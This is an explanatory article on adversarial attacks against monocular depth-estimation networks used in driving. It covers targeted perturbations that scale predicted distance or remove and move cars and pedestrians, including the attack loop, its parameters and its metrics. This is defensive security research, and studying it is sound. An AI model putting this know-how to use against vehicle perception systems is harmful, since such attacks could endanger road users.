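# Adversarial attacks on monocular depth estimation: removing objects and shifting predicted distance

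## Depth from a single image and how it is attacked

Monocular depth estimation uses a single camera image to predict the distance to every visible surface. A neural network takes the image and returns a depth map, an image-sized grid with one predicted distance per pixel. Engineers have tried such networks in drones, robots and driving software, mostly because a camera is far cheaper than a laser scanner. Photo software also uses depth maps to blur the background of portraits.

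An adversarial attack on one of these networks is a small change to the image, computed to make the depth map wrong. The map may place the whole street 10% farther away than it is, or show open road where a cyclist is riding. *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) sorts the possible attacks into types. *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (Wong, Cicek and Soatto, 2020) shows that an attacker can make networks output a false scene of the attacker's choice.

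### Why one image does not fix distance

A camera records the direction from which light arrives, but not how far the light has travelled. In the simplest camera model, an object of height H at distance Z appears f × H / Z pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels. An object's height in the image is therefore not enough to determine its distance, because all objects with the same ratio of height to distance appear equally tall. If f is 700, for example, a car 1.5 m high at 15 m, a van 3 m high at 30 m and a toy 5 cm high at half a metre all appear 70 pixels tall.

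The camera also makes depth ambiguous. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, a September 2026 survey of the field by Liu, Lyu and colleagues, illustrates how two cameras with different fields of view can take nearly the same picture of a room from different distances. A network that receives only the picture has no direct way to tell which camera took it.

People can still judge depth with one eye. Godard, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2016), in *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Left-Right Consistency*, list the cues they use: perspective, the known size of familiar objects, light and shade, and which object hides which. A depth network has to learn similar regularities from its training images. Because it infers depth from appearance, an attacker can try to change its prediction by slightly altering how the street looks, without moving anything in it.

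### Two ways to train a depth network

The direct way to train a depth network is to adjust it until its predictions come close to the true depth at the pixels where lidar, a sensor that uses laser pulses, has measured it. The survey by Liu and colleagues dates the modern form of this method to a 2014 network by Eigen and colleagues. Lidar measurements are expensive, and a single scan covers only about 5% of the pixels in a typical driving image. The training data that Zhang and colleagues used merge the scans of consecutive frames, but about 70% of the pixels still have no true depth.

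The other way needs no lidar. It relies on a second view of the same scene, and the 2016 paper by Godard and colleagues, which introduced a network called Monodepth, shows how it works with two cameras mounted side by side:

1. The network receives the left image only and predicts a disparity for each pixel. Disparity is the sideways shift of a point between the left and the right image.
2. A fixed geometric step uses these shifts to fetch colours from the right image and so rebuild the left one.
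3. Training compares the rebuilt image with the real left image and changes the network so as to reduce the difference.

A wrong disparity takes the wrong colour from the other view, so the network learns to predict geometry without being given any distances. On a plain wall, though, many wrong disparities give the right colour, and Godard and colleagues found that a network can reconstruct images well while predicting depth poorly. They added penalties for jagged disparity maps and for disagreement between the maps for the left and right views. After training, the network needs only one camera.

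Disparity converts to depth as depth = b × f / disparity, where b is the baseline (the distance between the two cameras) and f is the focal length in pixels. With a baseline of 0.54 m and the same focal length of 700 pixels, a disparity of 20 pixels gives a depth of 0.54 × 700 / 20 = 18.9 m. Halving the disparity doubles the depth to 37.8 m. For distant surfaces, a small error in disparity can cause a large error in depth. A drop from 20 pixels to 19 adds about 1 m, while a drop from 5 pixels to 4 adds about 19 m, moving the surface from about 76 m to about 95 m.

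Stereo training gives depth in metres because the baseline, the distance between the two cameras, is known in metres. The raw output may still need to be multiplied by a constant. *CCNeXt* (2025), a paper on stereo depth, notes that the widely used network Monodepth2 trains with a nominal baseline of 0.1 where the real one is 0.54 m, so its predictions need multiplying by 5.4. The correction is simple because the factor is the same for every image.

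When a network is trained on video, the second view is the next or previous frame from the same moving camera, and a second network has to estimate how far the camera moved in between. A point at depth D in one frame lands in the next at a position given by D × R × r + t, where r is the viewing ray of its pixel, R the camera's rotation and t its movement. If the networks double both the depths and the camera's movement, the whole expression doubles, but projection onto the image cancels the factor of two and the rebuilt frame is identical. A real street and a half-size model of it, filmed by a camera moving at half the speed, would give identical training signals, so video alone leaves the scale unknown.

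Researchers usually correct the scale of the predictions at test time. In median scaling, they multiply each predicted map by the number that makes its median match the median of the lidar values for that image, so the method requires lidar. In *3D Packing for Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, Guizilini, Ambruș and colleagues (2019) instead set the scale during training, by penalising any difference between the predicted camera movement and the vehicle's measured speed multiplied by elapsed time. At 10 m/s and ten frames a second, the camera must have moved 1 m between frames, and this known length sets the scale for all other distances.

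Making a scene appear "ten per cent nearer" is a meaningful target only if the network's output has a definite scale, so Wong and colleagues attacked the stereo version of Monodepth2. If the evaluation applied median scaling to each attacked image, it would remove any uniform change in scale that the attack had caused.

### The dataset and the networks

Most of the experiments use KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes recorded from a station wagon with two pairs of cameras and a lidar on its roof. It holds about 42,000 stereo pairs from 61 scenes, according to the survey *On the Synergies between Machine Learning and Binocular Stereo for Depth Estimation* (2020). For single-image work, KITTI's *Depth Completion Evaluation* page offers over 93,000 depth maps with the matching images and lidar scans. Wong and colleagues ran their attacks on 200 KITTI scenes with hand-drawn outlines of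 cars, people and other objects, and Zhang and colleagues used a validation set of 6,852 images. Both tested on pictures from one car with one arrangement of cameras, so their results may not hold for other setups.

In *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) describe Monodepth2, a compact convolutional network that can learn from stereo pairs, video or both. PackNet, by Guizilini and colleagues, learns from video and uses three-dimensional convolutions to keep fine detail that ordinary networks lose when they shrink the image internally. Wong and colleagues attacked both, along with the older Monodepth and, for indoor scenes, VNL, a supervised but lidar-free network. The four networks of Zhang and colleagues share one supervised design but differ in the image-recognition network at their core: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 or VGG-16.

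All of these models work only on the kind of scene they were trained on. A network trained on indoor photographs failed on KITTI, and one trained on KITTI failed indoors. Depth foundation models, which are large depth networks built on a general pretrained vision model and meant for any scene, changed this. The survey by Liu and colleagues attributes the gain mainly to the scale and variety of the training data and to strong pretrained encoders, the part of the network that turns an image into internal features. Depth Anything, a prominent example from 2024, was trained on 1.5 million labelled images and 62 million unlabelled ones, with machine-made depth maps as labels for the unlabelled images. Its encoder came from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. The second version trained its teacher network only on synthetic images, because computer graphics supply exact depth even for glass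 and thin poles.

Mixing so many sources raises the problem of scale again, since some datasets record metres and others only proportions. Many foundation models therefore predict relative depth, meaning that if D is a valid answer, so is αD + β for any positive scale α and any shift β. Others predict metric depth, in metres, and a few of those, such as UniDepth and Depth Pro, also estimate the camera's properties from the picture. In the survey's common test, the average relative error on KITTI fell from 9.6% for DPT, a transformer network from 2021, to 5.0% for MoGe, from 2025. The test applies the best-fitting scale and shift to each prediction before calculating the error, so both figures mainly measure how accurately a model recovers the shape of the scene, not absolute distance.

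The survey describes these models as robust, meaning that they work on unfamiliar scenes and cameras without further training, which is separate from resisting attack. Its closing list of open problems includes the sky, reflective surfaces, blurred object edges, flicker in video and the lack of usable confidence estimates, but not deliberate manipulation. A model that handles an unfamiliar foggy road may still fail under a perturbation computed against it, and only an attack experiment can show whether it does.

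### Perturbations and types of attack

A perturbation v is the change that the attacker computes and adds to the pixel values of the original image x, so the network receives x + v. The perturbation limit is the largest change allowed to any single value, and the attacker may usually change all of them. Wong and colleagues used limits between 0.002 and 0.02. On the 0-to-1 scale that such networks normally take as input, 0.02 is about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Zhang and colleagues mostly used a limit of 16 and steps of 1, which suggests the 0-to-255 scale. If so, their limit was about three times the largest one Wong and colleagues used. Any comparison of the two papers' results has to account for this difference.

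In this basic setting, the attacker edits the digital image after the camera has produced it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network itself, including its weights, and can compute its gradients, which show how a tiny change to each pixel value would move the output. The attacker follows these gradients in many small steps. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the network's weights or gradients, but can send it images and study the outputs, or compute a perturbation on another network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. A successful white-box attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists for a given network and image. It does not prove that an outsider could find it, and much of the disagreement about the practical danger is about whether one could.

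Attacks also differ in aim. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the depth map as wrong as possible, in any direction. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a false depth map and looks for a perturbation that makes the network output it. This target map may differ from the network's prediction for the unaltered image everywhere, or only inside an object mask, the set of pixels that belong to one car or pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues list universal attacks as a third type, but these differ in scope rather than aim. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern meant to work on many images, while the usual attack computes a new pattern for each.

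### Steering a whole map

Most research on adversarial attacks concerns classification, where a network picks one label from a fixed list. The attacker succeeds as soon as one wrong label scores higher than the right one. It helps the attacker that the label probabilities add up to one, because any probability the right label loses goes to the others.

A depth network has no such tipping point. Monodepth2 at its usual resolution of 640 × 192 pixels outputs 122,880 real numbers, and a targeted attack has to bring every one of them close to a prescribed value. If the network's original prediction is 20 m and the target is 22 m, a prediction of 25 m also fails. Wong and colleagues encountered this problem when they adapted an attack from image segmentation, which labels each pixel. That attack pushed the output away from the original answer and towards the target at the same time. The two pushes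 work together for labels, but for distances the push away from the original answer carried the prediction past the target.

The same image gives the attacker 368,640 colour values to adjust, but he must also preserve the predicted depth everywhere he does not want to change it. To delete a pedestrian cleanly, he has to alter the depth inside one outline and keep the road, the kerb and the parked cars where they were. This is difficult because the network computes all of these depths from overlapping parts of the image. An untargeted attacker can let the rest of the map change in any way.

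Success is therefore a matter of degree, and the papers measure it in different ways. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true depth across pixels, expressed in metres. Squaring makes large errors count for more. If 99 pixels out of 100 are exactly right and one is wrong by 40 m, the RMSE is 4 m. Even without an attack, the four networks of Zhang and colleagues have RMSEs of 4.2 to 4.7 m, and the stereo version of Monodepth2 has an RMSE of 4.96 m in the tests of Godard and colleagues. For an untargeted attack, a higher RMSE means a stronger attack. RMSE is a poor measure of attacks on single objects, because a pedestrian may fill less than one per cent of the image. For these attacks, Zhang and colleagues report the mean predicted depth inside the object mask, which they try to raise from about 21 m towards 100 m.

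Wong and colleagues measure error against the target depth. They take the difference between the attacked prediction and the target at each pixel, divide it by the target, and average over the image, so a low value means the attack succeeded. They call this absolute relative error. The name can mislead, because ordinary accuracy tests use it for error against the true depth, where a low value means the network is accurate. In their scaling attacks, the target is a multiple of the network's own unattacked prediction, so the calculation does not use the true distances.

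A low error against the target should also be compared with the error that an attack with no effect would produce. If the target puts everything 10% farther away and the attack has no effect, a prediction of 20 m stays at 20 m where the target is 22 m, so the error is 2/22, or 9.1%. For a target 10% nearer, the error is 11.1%, and for shifts of 5% it is about 5%. An error of 3% is therefore fairly good for an attacker who wanted a 10% shift but mediocre for one who wanted 5%.

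## Making the whole scene look nearer or farther

An attacker can create a believable false scene by changing only the scale of the real one. Wong and colleagues started with this case, in which the attack multiplies all the predicted distances by one factor and every car, kerb and tree keeps its place in the image. The resulting depth map still shows an ordinary street, with no hole or floating object that might give the attack away.

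### The target and the loss

Call the depth network f and the image x, so that f(x) is the depth map the network predicts without an attack. The target depth map is then

d = (1 + α) × f(x)

Setting α to 0.10 puts everything 10% farther away, and −0.10 brings everything 10% nearer. The main experiments used shifts of 5% and 10% in both directions. For a car that the network places at 20 m, the four targets are 18, 19, 21 and 22 m.

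The attacker needs a perturbation v that brings f(x + v) as close as possible to d, while no single value in v exceeds the perturbation limit. To measure how far the prediction still is from the target, Wong and colleagues define a loss, a number that the attacker then reduces step by step:

loss = |f(x + v) − d| / d

This is again the error against the target, combined over all pixels. Dividing by d makes the loss relative, so a 1 m miss counts as 0.20 where the target is 5 m and 0.02 where it is 50 m. Without the division, both misses would count equally, and distant buildings, where misses of several metres are common, could outweigh the car in front.

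The attack therefore minimises the same measure that Wong and colleagues use to judge success. This is reasonable for studying what an attacker can achieve, but it favours their method in any comparison with an attack that minimises something else.

A low loss shows that the attacker controls the output, but the resulting distance may still be correct, because the target is a multiple of the network's own prediction. If the network places a car at 20 m that is really 22 m away, an attack that increases the predicted distance by exactly 10% corrects the mistake.

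### Why a method from segmentation overshoots

They compared their attack with their adaptation of Dense Adversarial Generation (DAG), a segmentation attack that Xie and colleagues published in 2017. DAG pushes the prediction towards the target and away from the original answer. For labels, the push away from the original answer is limited because a probability cannot fall below zero.

Predicted distance in metres has no upper limit, so an attack can push it past the target. Suppose a pixel's original prediction is 20 m, its target is 22 m, and the attacker minimises a score equal to the prediction's gap from the target minus its gap from the original. The score falls from 2 − 0 = 2 at 20 m to 1 − 1 = 0 at 21 m and 0 − 2 = −2 at 22 m, so both terms move the prediction towards the target. Beyond 22 m the two terms cancel and the score stays at −2 (3 − 5 at 25 m, 18 − 20 at 40 m), so nothing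 returns the prediction to 22 m. Squaring the gaps makes this worse, because the score then falls from −4 at 22 m to −16 at 25 m, and minimising it pushes the prediction further past the target.

Wong and colleagues dropped DAG's push term from their loss. In their tests of 5% and 10% shifts, DAG consistently produced higher errors than this simpler loss under the same perturbation limit, and its results generally varied more from image to image.

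One NeurIPS reviewer considered the paper by Wong and colleagues a small advance, arguing that it changed the objective function without adding a new method and that researchers would expect a depth network to fail under a white-box attack anyway. The first point is largely right. The second concerns whether an attack works, but the experiments also measure how precisely an attacker can set the distances.

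### The loop

The attack itself is short:

1. Start with v = 0, so that the first image is the unaltered one.
2. Clip v. Any value above the perturbation limit becomes the limit, and any value below minus the limit becomes minus the limit.
3. Run the network on x + v and calculate the loss.
4. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every value in v, multiply it by a step size called the learning rate, and subtract the result from v.
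5. Return to step 2, for 500 rounds in all.

Subtracting the gradient lowers the loss if the step is small enough. Training a network uses the same procedure, but changes the network's weights instead of the image. The loop as printed ends on a gradient step, so the attacker would have to clip once more to ensure that the final perturbation stays within the limit.

Wong and colleagues tried seven learning rates between 0.1 and 10 and found that the best one depended on the limit. For Monodepth2, the main network in these tests, 0.1 worked best at a limit of 0.002 and 5 at a limit of 0.02. They also tried between 200 and 1,000 steps and found little improvement beyond 500. The results below therefore come from an attack tuned to the network, as a white-box attacker would tune it.

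### How tiny changes add up

Changing one colour value by 0.02 barely affects the predicted depth. The attack works because it makes hundreds of thousands of such changes at once, all chosen to shift the predicted depth in the same direction.

An invented predictor, far simpler than a real network, shows the arithmetic. Suppose that it calculates the depth of one surface as a weighted sum of all the colour values in the image:

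depth = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

At Monodepth2's usual resolution, n is 368,640. Suppose the weights average 0.0003 m in size, with some positive and some negative. Changing one colour value from zero to full brightness then moves the predicted surface by about 0.3 mm.

To make the surface look farther away, the attacker adds 0.02 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts 0.02 wherever it is negative. Every change now increases the depth, by 0.000006 m on average, and together they give

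368,640 × 0.02 × 0.0003 m ≈ 2.2 m

The computed pattern moves a surface at 20 m to 22.2 m. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect, because about half of its changes increase the depth and half reduce it. If all the weights are the same size, the noise typically moves the surface by the effect of one change multiplied by the square root of the number of changes (368,640), or about 607, which comes to less than 4 mm. The computed pattern moves the surface about 600 times as far, although neither changes any colour value by more than 0.02. A network can therefore perform well on noisy images and still fail under attack.

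A real network's response to one pixel depends on the others, so the network is not a weighted sum. The gradient gives weights that are accurate only near the current image, so the attacker recalculates it at every step. The attacker also has to control 122,880 depths with one perturbation. Scaling is an easier case because they all have to move in the same direction.

A demonstration by Wong and colleagues suggests that treating the network as linear is still a fair approximation for small shifts. They computed one perturbation to bring a scene 10% nearer and another to move it 10% farther away, then added the two. The sum was much smaller than either perturbation, so the two were nearly negatives of each other. The same would happen if the network were a weighted sum of its inputs, because reversing every sign in the perturbation would reverse the shift. They also found that adding both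 perturbations to the image left the predicted depth map nearly unchanged, but this follows from how little remained after the two were summed.

### How far the predictions moved

Wong and colleagues ran the attack on Monodepth2 for their 200 KITTI scenes. With a limit of 0.02, it reached all four targets with an average error below about 0.5%. An attack with no effect would have had an error of about 10% on the 10% targets, so this one produced almost all of the intended change. For a surface with a target of 22 m, an error of 0.5% is 11 cm.

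Cutting the limit tenfold, to 0.002, weakened the attack less than one might expect. The predictions ended about 1% from the 5% targets and about 3% from the 10% targets. If the whole of that 3% is a shortfall, a car at 20 m that the attacker wanted to appear at 22 m would appear at about 21.3 m, two-thirds of the way. The same limit would have shifted the invented predictor's estimate by only 0.22 m, so Monodepth2 was roughly six times as sensitive.

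On the usual 0-to-1 scale, the 0.002 limit in this result is about half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Saving the attacked image to such a file would round every change to either zero or a full step, so an attacker working at this limit would have to feed unrounded numbers straight into the network.

Wong and colleagues then increased the shift until the attack failed at each limit. The table shows the largest shifts they report and also gives each limit in brightness steps.

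| Perturbation limit | Brightness steps out of 255 | Largest shift, nearer or farther | Average error against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.5 | about 15% | "reasonable" |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | about 20% | "reasonable" |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 30% | under 5% |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 45% | under 2% |

A shift of 45% moves a car from 20 m to 29 m or to 11 m. The supplement by Wong and colleagues gives two different limits for achieving this shift, 0.02 in the discussion of larger shifts and 0.01 in the discussion of failure cases. The 0.01 is almost certainly a mistake, because the same passage reports errors of up to 5% at a shift of 30% with that limit, and the attack is unlikely to become more accurate as the shift grows.

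"Reasonable" overstates the results at the two smallest limits. At 0.002, the attack already missed the 10% targets by about 3%, and a 15% target is harder. Beyond the shifts in the table, each additional 5% shift added about 4% to the error at these two limits. The error would grow nearly the same way if the prediction had stopped moving. For example, a car stuck at 23 m, 15% beyond its original 20 m, misses a target of 24 m by 4.2%. At these larger shifts, the perturbation is already as large as the limit allows.

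At the larger limits, Wong and colleagues found that the spread of the errors grew sharply with the shift. At a 45% shift, the attack no longer worked consistently, even though its average error stayed low. An attacker with one particular image in mind could not rely on the average, but with white-box access could check the result before using the image.

Wong and colleagues also found that large shifts away from the camera generally had lower errors than large shifts towards it. This may be partly because they measure error as a percentage of the target distance. For a car at 20 m, the 30% targets are 26 m and 14 m. Missing by 1 m is an error of 3.8% for the 26 m target and 7.1% for the 14 m target, so the same miss in metres gives a larger error when the target is nearer. A reviewer of their paper asked for errors in metres, grouped by distance, and later accepted their response.

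The perturbations were strongest along the outlines of objects and on the road, in much the same places whether the scene was to come nearer or move away. Wong and colleagues also give a figure for the total change in each perturbation. Only the ratios between these figures are informative, because they cannot be averages per colour value: for some targets, the figure exceeds the limit on the change to any single value. Perturbations for 10% shifts changed the image about 1.3 times as much as those for 5% shifts, and the amounts were nearly equal in the two directions. Perturbations that made the network output a left-right mirror image of the scene changed the image about twice as much as those for a 10% shift.

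Wong and colleagues describe these amounts as what each target requires, but the experiment does not establish that. The loss does not favor small perturbations. The limit caps each value, but below that cap the loop can produce a larger perturbation than necessary. A weaker perturbation might have achieved the same 5% shift.

### What viewers noticed

A limit on each pixel value is only an indirect measure of whether people can see a perturbation. The same reviewer doubted that there was enough support for calling the changes invisible and suggested asking people to tell attacked images from unaltered ones. Wong and colleagues report such a test in their published supplement. They showed 28 people 40 pairs of images and asked whether the images in each pair were the same. Twenty pairs showed the unaltered original twice, and the other 20 included one image with a perturbation at the highest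 limit, 0.02. The perturbations came from attacks that scaled the scene by 10% in either direction or flipped it horizontally or vertically. On average, people identified one of the 20 altered images.

Changes are easier to spot with the original alongside than in a single picture, so missing 19 out of 20 is good evidence that they are hard to see in still images. But Wong and colleagues do not state how large the images were on the screen, how long viewers could look, or how often viewers called two identical images different. Without that last figure, it is unclear whether the one correct answer reflects a visible difference or a guess.

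In video, the attacker computes a new perturbation for every frame, so the pattern can change from one frame to the next, and the reviewer expected any flicker to be very noticeable. The test with pairs of still images cannot show whether it is. The test also covers no perturbation stronger than 0.02, so it probably doesn't cover those of Zhang and colleagues.

How much a perturbation's visibility matters depends on who looks at the images. An engineer who inspects recorded images might notice a strange texture. In a moving vehicle, the images usually go straight to the software, so a perturbation that a person could easily see might go unnoticed. Detection software might also find changes that people can't see.

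### Twelve seconds per image

Wong and colleagues needed about 12 seconds to compute one perturbation on a GeForce GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card from 2016. Nearly all of that time went into running Monodepth2 500 times at 22 milliseconds each. This is fast enough for research, since the card could compute 3,200 perturbations (four targets at four limits for 200 images) in about 11 hours.

Computing the perturbation takes 12 seconds, which is far too slow for an attack on a moving car. At 10 m/s the car travels 120 m in that time, so the image the attacker worked on is out of date. The computation would have to run 120 times faster to keep up with a camera that takes ten frames a second. Wong and colleagues concluded that their perturbations could not cause harm outside research, partly because of this delay and partly because a perturbation made for one network did not work on another.

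The argument from time is the weaker of the two. Faster hardware shortens every step, and an attacker who accepts a less exact result can stop earlier. At the same speed, 200 steps would take under five seconds. Time also matters little if the attacker has the image in advance, for example when tampering with stored recordings. As a defence, blurring the image or training the network on attacked images reduced these shifts but did not eliminate them.

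An attacker can also avoid the delay by doing the computation beforehand. In a later paper, *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets*, Berger, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), including Wong and Soatto, computed a single set of perturbations that distorts the predicted geometry when added to any image pair in a dataset. They attacked stereo networks, which calculate disparity from two cameras, so the result does not carry over directly to networks that use one image. It does show that an attack on predicted geometry need not be recomputed for each picture.

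Even with a ready-made digital pattern, an attacker needs access to the image after the camera captures it and before the network receives it. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* by projecting light onto the object itself. They tested candidate patterns in the real scene and found some that made parts of objects disappear from the predicted depth.

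## Moving and removing single objects

In research on depth attacks, making an object "disappear" can mean two things. The attack may blend the object into its surroundings, so that the depth map shows unbroken road or wall where it stands, as Wong and colleagues tried to do. Or it may increase the object's predicted distance until a driver would no longer have to react to it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a target distance of 100 m. The two aims need different target depth maps, and a metric that measures success at one can be misleading for the other.

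### Two targets for the same car

Both attacks need an object mask M, which is 1 at every pixel of the object and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a depth map by M, pixel by pixel, keeps only the depths on the object, and multiplying it by 1 − M keeps only the rest. With f(x) again standing for the network's prediction on the unaltered image, Wong and colleagues set the target to

d = (1 − M) × f(x) + M × fill

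To get the fill, they take the predicted depths along the object's outline and interpolate linearly across the gap. The target of Zhang and colleagues is

d = (1 − M) × y + M × C

where y is the true depth and C is one fixed distance, 100 m in their main experiments.

Suppose that three pixels of a car at 12 m lie between a background pixel at 30 m and another at 34 m. The two targets for this row are:

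| | Background | Car | Car | Car | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 30 m | 12 m | 12 m | 12 m | 34 m |
| Interpolated from the outline | 30 m | 31 m | 32 m | 33 m | 34 m |
| Constant far distance | 30 m | 100 m | 100 m | 100 m | 34 m |

The interpolated depths rise evenly, so the row doesn't show where the car was. With the constant depth, the row jumps from 30 m to 100 m and back to 34 m, which leaves a car-shaped hole in the target map.

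Such a hole is physically impossible on a road. If a camera is 1.5 m above flat ground and a crate 75 cm high stands 15 m ahead, the crate hides the road between 15 m and 30 m. Because the camera looks down at the crate, setting the crate's pixels to a depth of 100 m puts them between 3.5 m and 8.5 m below the road surface.

Interpolating depth from the bottom of the crate to the top comes much closer to an empty road. Halfway up, the hidden road is 20 m away and the interpolated depth is 22.5 m, so the road appears to dip by about 19 cm. (Interpolating disparity instead would reproduce a flat road exactly.) Software that checks whether the ground is plausible could detect the hole far more easily than the dip, but software that looks only for things standing above the road would detect neither.

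The fill also depends on the outline. If the outline runs slightly inside the car, the depths along it belong to the car, and interpolation rebuilds a car at 12 m. Depth networks tend to blur the edges of objects, so even an accurate outline may pick up depths between the car's and the background's.

The targets also differ outside the mask. Wong and colleagues use the network's original prediction at every pixel there, so a perfect attack would leave those depths unchanged. Zhang and colleagues use the lidar depths, which are missing at most pixels. If their loss skips the missing pixels, as losses for training on lidar usually do, it doesn't penalize changes to the predictions there.

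Their loss also squares the errors. An object pixel that stays at 21 m when the target is 100 m adds 79², or 6,241, to the loss, while a background pixel that is off by 5 m adds only 25. Moving one object pixel to the target would therefore lower the loss even if it threw 200 background pixels off by 5 m each. Large errors dominate much less in the relative error that Wong and colleagues minimise.

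Both meanings of "disappear" are still in use. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) treats them as separate modes. "Further" maximises a car's predicted distance, while "Disappear" makes its predicted depth match the scene's. The paper reports a depth error of about 19 in "Further" mode and between 9.5 and 11.7 in "Disappear" mode. The smaller error does not necessarily mean a weaker attack, because matching the background requires a smaller change in the car's predicted depth.

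*SAAM* (2023) conceals objects with a simpler fill that gives every object pixel the same depth as the surroundings. In the row above, all three car pixels might become 32 m. *DepthVanish* (2025) attacks stereo networks and defines disappearance as a predicted disparity of zero, which corresponds to infinite depth.

### Removing cars, cyclists and pedestrians

Wong and colleagues removed objects with the same loss and loop they had used to scale whole scenes, changing only the target. Their pictures show cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians missing from the output of Monodepth2, with road or background in their place. In the paper's opening example, they remove the car directly ahead, using the largest perturbation limit, 0.02.

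The attack can remove some objects and leave others. In one picture, several pedestrians disappear while another, on the right, remains. In a second, a truck and a car on the right disappear but the cars in the middle of the road stay, which leaves a believable motorway scene. The perturbation was strongest on the object but extended into the rest of the image. When Wong and colleagues confined it to the object or to its surroundings, parts of the object often remained.

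This evidence consists of pictures. The paper gives no success rate for removal, no count of the objects attempted and no average error inside the mask. The pictures show that an attacker with full access to the network can remove some objects completely, but not how often the attack works. Wong and colleagues could have measured this, since all 200 scenes come with hand-drawn outlines. For example, they could have tried to remove every outlined car and person, and counted an object as removed if 95% of its pixels came within 10% of the fill.

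*BadDepth* (2025) studies backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a network's training so that a chosen trigger later causes the error. It, too, uses pictures of example scenes as part of its evidence that the depth outside the targeted region stays intact.

### Moving an object and imposing another scene

To move an object, the attacker has to fill the region where it stands in the target depth map and paste its depths in somewhere else. The network then has to predict the depths of a car or a cyclist where the image shows only road or sky. Wong and colleagues moved objects by about 8% to the left and right and by about 42% upwards.

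If these percentages refer to the width and height of the image, the shifts are large. KITTI images average 1,242 × 375 pixels, so 8% of the width is about 99 pixels and 42% of the height is about 158 pixels. With a focal length of 700 pixels, an object at 20 m would move 2.8 m sideways, which is most of a lane, or 4.5 m upward. In the pictures, a cyclist shifted to the left ends up in front of the camera car, and a truck shifted to the right ends up in the wrong lane, where it looks like oncoming traffic.

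Shifting cars upward makes them float above the street. This would be of little use to an attacker, but it shows that the network can output a car-shaped surface where no car could be. The perturbation was concentrated on the object and on the place it moved to. As with removal, Wong and colleagues show examples but give no error figures for moved objects.

An attacker can also do without a mask and impose the depth of a different scene. The target is then the network's own prediction for a second image:

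d = f(x₂)

With targets of this kind, Wong and colleagues removed cars from the predicted depth maps and replaced a road sign with trees. They also added walls and vegetation to open streets and turned a city street full of vehicles into an open road. The total change to the image was about 2.2 times that used to shift the whole scene by 10%, and slightly more than that used to produce a mirror image of the scene.

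They took the second image from the same kind of driving data that the network was trained on. Both scenes therefore have near road at the bottom and distant surfaces higher up, which limits how much of the predicted depth the attack has to change. When they tried to turn the predicted scene upside down, they mostly failed.

Wong and colleagues also tested perturbations designed to mirror the predicted scene at a quarter, half and three-quarters of full strength. The predicted scene changed gradually, with some parts flipping before others. An attacker can therefore adjust the effect by scaling an existing perturbation instead of computing a new one, though the intermediate depth maps match neither the real scene nor the target.

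A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Wong and colleagues objected that it gave pictures but no measurements for the preset scenes, and that it was unclear how the targets were obtained. The reviewer suggested a more systematic test, using the depth maps of earlier or later frames from the same video as targets. The published paper does not include this test.

The test would also have had practical interest, because an attacker who imposed the depth map from half a second earlier on a car travelling at 10 m/s would make every stationary object ahead appear about 5 m too far away. The false scene would be consistent, since the camera had recorded that street moments before.

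### People are harder to shift than vehicles

Wong and colleagues do give measurements for a milder local attack, in which they scaled the depth of a whole category of objects and left everything else in place. The mask M now covers all pixels of the category, such as every vehicle in the image, and the target is

d = (1 − M) × f(x) + (1 + α) × M × f(x)

with α again set to 5% or 10% in either direction. The categories differed widely:

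| Category | Error on 5% targets | Error on 10% targets |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, nature | about 0.5% | about 1% |
| People, traffic signs | about 3% | about 6% |

The people category includes the bicycles that cyclists are riding. In the supplement, Wong and colleagues rank sky and nature as the easiest to shift, followed by buildings, vehicles and flat surfaces such as road. The supplement also gives errors of roughly 2% to 6% for category attacks, even at the larger limits, which conflicts with the 1% for vehicles. The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact values.

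An error of 6% on a 10% target is poor for the attacker, because an attack with no effect would have an error of 9% to 11%. If the network places a person at 20 m and the attacker wants 22 m, a 6% shortfall puts the attacked prediction at 20.7 m, about a third of the way. For a vehicle with the same target, a 1% shortfall would put it at 21.8 m, about nine-tenths of the way.

This comparison assumes that the errors are averages over the mask. Wong and colleagues' formula does not mention a mask, but an average over the whole image would not explain the figures well. If an attack completely failed to move people who fill 1% of the picture, that would add only about 0.1% to a whole-image average. If the errors cover only the mask, they leave out any damage to the rest of the depth map.

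Pedestrians vanish completely in the removal pictures, yet the measurements suggest that the attack can barely move people by even 2 m. Wong and colleagues may have shown favourable cases of removal. They also chose which individuals to remove, whereas in the category attack they had to shift every person in the image at once, including small and distant ones.

The loss may explain some of the gap. For a person who fills 1% of the image, a 10% shift lowers the average loss by about 0.09%. Removing a person at 12 m from in front of a background at 32 m lowers it by about 0.63%, because the original prediction falls short of the 32 m target by 20/32. Removal can therefore disturb the rest of the map about seven times as much as the shift can and still lower the loss. An attacker who cared only about people could give their pixels more weight in the loss, and might then do better than these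 figures.

### Pushing objects towards 100 m

Zhang and colleagues tested their object attacks on a much larger scale. They ran Mask R-CNN, a network that detects and outlines objects, on the 6,852 images of their validation set and kept the outlines of cars, people and riders. They used lidar to select the objects with an average distance below 50 m. They compared three ways of computing the perturbation for each of their four networks.

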